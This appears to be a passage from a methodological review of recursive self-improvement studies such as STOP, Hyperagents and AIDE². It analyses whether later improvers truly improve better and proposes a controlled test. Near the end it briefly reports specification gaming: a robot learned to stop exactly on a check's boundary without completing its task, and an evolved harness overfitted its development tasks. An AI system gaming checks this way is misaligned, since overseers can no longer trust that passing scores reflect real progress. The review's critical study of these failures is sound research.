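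Their proof assumes that one can detach an improver from the system it works on and attach it to another. This is awkward for an agent that rewrites its own code, since the improver and the program it improves are the same, but easy in STOP, where one can give the same program to two different improvers.

### What STOP compared

STOP does better in the audit than its critics might expect. Freezing the language model, which is what critics usually object to, makes the comparison cleaner because only the code differs between an early improver and a late one. Zelikman and colleagues scored every improver with the same simple starting program for the parity puzzle, the same new puzzles and the same limits, so their measure of progress already included a same-start comparison.

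STOP is the oldest of the 26 studies. Chen and colleagues also looked at 20 well-known works that another survey had picked as representative. Eight of them claimed a better improver, but only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point. Chen and colleagues code its result as "mixed" because self-application helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

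With GPT-4, there is direct evidence for the weak reading, that later improvers are better at improving an ordinary solution. Given the same starting program for the parity task, they produced better programs than earlier improvers did. Testing the strong reading would require giving earlier and later improvers the same improver to improve, which Zelikman and colleagues didn't do.

The audit doesn't separate these cases. It requires identical starting artifacts, but the artifact may be a puzzle program, a skill, a whole agent or another improver. The four systems it counts therefore may not all satisfy the strong reading.

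### Other comparisons from the same start

The clearest positive result among the four comes from MetaRSI, a 2026 system by Zihan Tan and others that revises its own improver. According to Chen and colleagues, the researchers had the original and updated improvers work on separate copies of the same released system, with the same budget and sealed data. The updated improver added 7.2 points, and the original added 4.9.

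This comparison is more useful for judging an improver than a rising curve of scores, but the points still measure how well each copy performed afterwards. To learn whether the better copy was also better at making improvements, someone would have to have both copies work on something else.

Two of the four comparisons are less relevant to STOP. Sivia, a system that learns to draw, applied its initial and learned methods of updating skills to the same skill, and the learned method did better. MASS tested its model as the optimizer of a workflow before and after a round of training, and the later version did better. But the same model also acts as agent and evaluator. Chen and colleagues point out that MASS's gains appear in scores given by AI judges, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were roughly flat (37.5 to 35.2, and 62.6 to 61.1).

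AIDE², described earlier, rewrites the code of a research agent. One of its experiments comes closest to the strong reading, but it isn't among the 26 because the researchers didn't claim to have a better improver. They used two agents as the rewriter, one that the system had discovered and one that people had engineered. Each ran three times from the same starting point, and the two arms ended at 0.780 and 0.782.

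The researchers called this result inconclusive, which is right for three runs per arm. It is still the most relevant result here on whether skill at ordinary tasks carries over to improving improvers. AIDE² selects agents for how well they do research. If that selection had also made the discovered agent much better at rewriting research agents, even a small test might have shown it. This test showed no such advantage, though it could easily have missed a moderate one for either agent.

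### Holding the improver fixed for a whole run

Seven of the 26 studies used a different design, which requires two full runs: one in which each new improver replaces the last, and one that uses the original improver throughout. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of systems such as robots that learn by acting in the physical world, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) call the second run a fixed-improver control. Zelikman and colleagues don't report one for STOP.

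This control tests whether it is worth letting the improver change. A gain over the fixed improver is evidence that the changes helped at some point. It can't show that a late improver is better than an early one at the same job, because after the first round the two runs are improving different systems. If the changing improver makes one lucky fix in round two that leaves its system much easier to improve, it will finish ahead even if its later versions are no more skilled than the original.

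The audit puts the previous section's experiment with updated teachers in this group. The same caution applies to it, because the updated teachers were also teaching better students by then.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) had a control of this kind, with a frozen agent making all the modifications. Even in the full system, only part of the improver can change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hyperagents* that a fixed, handmade procedure analyzes past results and the agent's code, then writes the instructions for each self-modification. Their own system makes this procedure editable too. A "hyperagent" is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The language models stay frozen, as in STOP.

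They ran their system five times, for 100 iterations each, on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules by which a simulated four-legged robot learns a movement. Agents practiced writing rules for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. In the control, the initial meta agent did all the rewriting. The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

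| Task | Initial agent | Meta agent fixed | Meta agent free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

Much of the large contrast in paper review may be due to formatting. The researchers acknowledge that the initial agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required form. There are only two possible answers, so an agent that guessed at random in the required form would score about 0.5. In a typical run, the fixed meta agent never produced task agents that overcame the formatting problem. This is a real failure to improve, but it is weak evidence of how much better the changing meta agent was at the harder part of the job.

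Robot reward design is the more informative test. With a fixed meta agent, the median score rose from 0.060 to 0.213, about half of the total gain, so a good part of the progress didn't depend on changing the improver, though the rest apparently did. However, an agent that failed the preliminary check on either task got no full trial on the other, so formatting trouble may have lowered the robot scores too.

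Zhang and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05) on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the five runs are the pairs being compared, the exact test can give p < 0.05 only if it is one-sided and all five differences are in the same direction. That is decent evidence that a difference exists, but weak evidence of its size. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions to the two jobs by hand. This version reached 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly below the hyperagents. A changing improver therefore did about as well as one that people had adjusted for the task, which is useful when nobody is available to adjust it.

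The researchers then tried to measure the ability to improve in isolation. In their measure, improvement@k, a fixed meta agent generates up to k new task agents from a given starting agent. The score is how far the best of them beats the starting agent on a test. They applied the measure, with k = 50, to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The initial meta agent had a median score of zero. Meta agents from the earlier runs achieved large gains, although they had never worked on mathematics.

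In this experiment, however, the evolved meta agents were transferred together with their own task agents. Chen and colleagues therefore did not count it as a same-start comparison, because the starting points differed as well as the improvers. The version of *Hyperagents* dated November 3, 2026, after the audit's cutoff, reports a further test in which the transferred meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. If this result holds, it answers most of the objection, but it still concerns the production of task agents and so falls under the weak reading. *Hyperagents* itself says that its results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

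### Withholding what the improver has learned

An improver might do better because of something it learned in earlier rounds or for another reason, such as a bug fix by a person. Researchers can distinguish these causes by running the same improver with and without what it learned. Luo and colleagues call this comparison a frozen-knowledge control and base their definition of recursion on it.

Luo and colleagues distinguish three roles, using the running example of a robot that keeps missing a grasp. The learner is the robot's controller. The learning procedure determines which attempts to collect, how to judge them and how to train on them. The improver revises that procedure. If a new procedure trains identical robots better than the old one did, they call this "procedure improvement", but they don't yet call it recursive.

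Recursion requires two further links. The first (R1) is that knowledge kept from earlier repairs makes the improver better, so that on new failures it designs procedures that teach identical learners better than its earlier version could. The second (R2) is that the improved improver helps produce its own next improvement. The revised version must outperform both the improver it came from and a revision of that same improver made without the acquired knowledge.

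In STOP, one program plays two of these roles. An improver acts as the learning procedure when it works on a parity program, and as the improver in Luo and colleagues' sense when it works on an improver. The published same-start comparison tested it only as the learning procedure.

The definitions carry over easily, because everything a STOP run acquires is in the code. Withholding the acquired knowledge therefore means giving the job back to the seed. Write I_0 for the seed, I_T for the last improver of a run, and I(J) for the program that improver I returns when asked to improve some other improver J. The first link then becomes

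û(I_T(J)) > û(I_0(J))

and the second becomes

û(I_T(I_T)) > û(I_T) and û(I_T(I_T)) > û(I_0(I_T)).

The last inequality is the hardest to satisfy. For example, I_T might score 70 and rewrite itself into a program that scores 74. If the seed can also turn the same 70-point program into one that scores 74, then I_T's acquired code contributed nothing, even though the step looks like recursion. GPT-4 and a good starting point would have been enough. A rising score in a STOP run doesn't rule this out, because the seed is never run on the later programs.

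Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set a lower threshold. They grade evidence from L0 to L3. At L0, a system adapts within one attempt and then forgets. At L1, it keeps a better skill. At L2, it revises part of its own improvement process and keeps using the revision. L3 requires the revised process to produce greater gains than the unrevised one when both start from the same learners, with matched resources and independent tests, but it doesn't require the process to be good at revising itself.

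STOP's results with GPT-4 come close to the top level by that standard, provided one accepts that the resources matched. By Luo and colleagues' standard, the same results reach only procedure improvement, and both links remain untested. This is the same disagreement as the one between the weak and the strong reading. Luo and colleagues conclude that no physical robot study they reviewed has isolated a gain due to recursion, so neither group can cite one that settles the matter.

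Han and colleagues specify more precisely what has to be identical. The two learners must share the same controller, memory and statistics for scaling their inputs. The update code and any memory that belongs to the improver are transferred with it. This rules out the problem with the transferred hyperagents, where part of the learner was transferred too.

### Equal limits and equal spending

In their audit, Chen and colleagues list STOP's comparison of improvers as having a matched budget, because every improver had the same limits on calls to the model and to the utility. They give STOP only partial credit on whether it was compared with a rival method at an equal budget. Improvers with the same limits can still use different amounts of their budget, and the improver that beat the seed on five new tasks collects three times as many answers as the seed does.

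Collecting more answers can produce a large gain by itself. In the spam-filter example, collecting fifteen answers instead of five raises the chance of getting at least one good one from 67% to 96.5%. Someone with the same budget could have run the old scaffold three times and kept the best result.

Of the 90 studies, 78 compare their system with some baseline, but only 33 (37%) give a non-recursive baseline the same budget as the loop. Without that comparison, it is hard to assess a claim that a scaffold has learned to improve things, because the obvious alternative is to spend the same money on more sampling.

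More search can also raise the score on the development tasks while doing little for performance on other tasks. RRSI, one of the studies in the audit, rewrites agent harnesses under restraints meant to stop them fitting the development tasks too closely. Without the restraints, the evolved harness got the highest development score of any version, 92.8, but it averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the unevolved harness. If a comparison judges improvers on the tasks that shaped them, the later one will have an advantage unrelated to its skill at improvement.

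The scoring can fail in the same way. In a robotics study with 123 rounds of self-improvement, each accepted change had passed repeated checks, but the robot never completed its target task. The check for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around the object, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

### The test STOP lacks

The missing experiment would give I_0 and I_T the same third improver to rewrite and compare what they return. I_0's own code would be a poor starting program because I_T descends from it and might get credit for restoring changes that an earlier round had already found. I_T's code would also be a poor choice because it is longer and I_0 might struggle with it. A plain beam search written by a person would favor neither. Because the result could depend on the starting program, it would be better to average over several, as long as the researchers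 name them in advance.

Both improvers should then use the same number of tokens. If the seed improver finishes early, it should start again on the same program until it has used as many tokens as the other, keeping the best rewrite. The comparison would then include the simpler alternative of sampling more. Researchers should also score the final rewrites on new puzzles and at least one other kind of task, again with equal token use, and with scoring code that played no part in the search. This is necessary because the chosen rewrite's original score will usually be partly due to luck. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, the best candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases.

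If the final scores of rewrites by the same improver had a standard deviation of five points, which is only an assumption, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points between two improvers would require about 44 rewrites from each. With three from each, as in the AIDE² comparison, the true difference would have to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection. At STOP's rate of roughly 3,000 model calls per round, 88 rewrites would take 264,000 calls, about as many as nine runs of ten rounds.

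The 44 rewrites should come from several I_Ts, each produced by a separate STOP run. A single improver could be good at rewriting by luck, and more rewrites from it would only measure that one improver more precisely. The experiment also needs at least two language models, with every improver tested on each, since an improver may have adapted to the tendencies of the model that wrote it.

If the rewrites by I_T score clearly higher, self-application has produced improvers that are better at producing improvers, and STOP meets the strong reading, at least for one step and for these starting programs. Having I_0 and I_T each rewrite I_T's own code would then test Luo and colleagues' second link with little extra work. Neither test would show how many rounds the advantage lasts.

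If the two improvers instead perform equally well, with an interval narrow enough to rule out any useful difference, STOP would meet only the weak reading. Its progress over several rounds would have come from giving GPT-4 a better program to work on each time, rather than from using a better improver. A wide interval around zero would not support that conclusion, and more runs would be needed.

I_T could also do worse. The score û rewards skill at puzzles, so a long enough search may produce improvers that are better at puzzles but less able to handle longer programs, as happened with some of GPT-3.5's improvers. In that case it would make sense to keep the seed as the permanent rewriter and use the evolved improvers only for ordinary tasks.

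If I_T had an advantage with one model but not with the other, the skill would depend on the combination of code and model. This would count as self-improvement for someone who intends to keep that model, but the gain wouldn't carry over to the next model. If I_T won when both improvers had the same limits but lost its lead when both used the same amount, it would have learned to use more of its allowance.

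Han and colleagues suggest comparing improvers both on common data and interactively. For STOP, the common-data comparison would have I_0 and I_T choose from the same pool of rewrites already written by GPT-4. In the interactive comparison, each would write its own requests to GPT-4. An improver that wins on the common pool is better at recognizing improvements. If it wins only interactively, its advantage is in asking GPT-4 for them.
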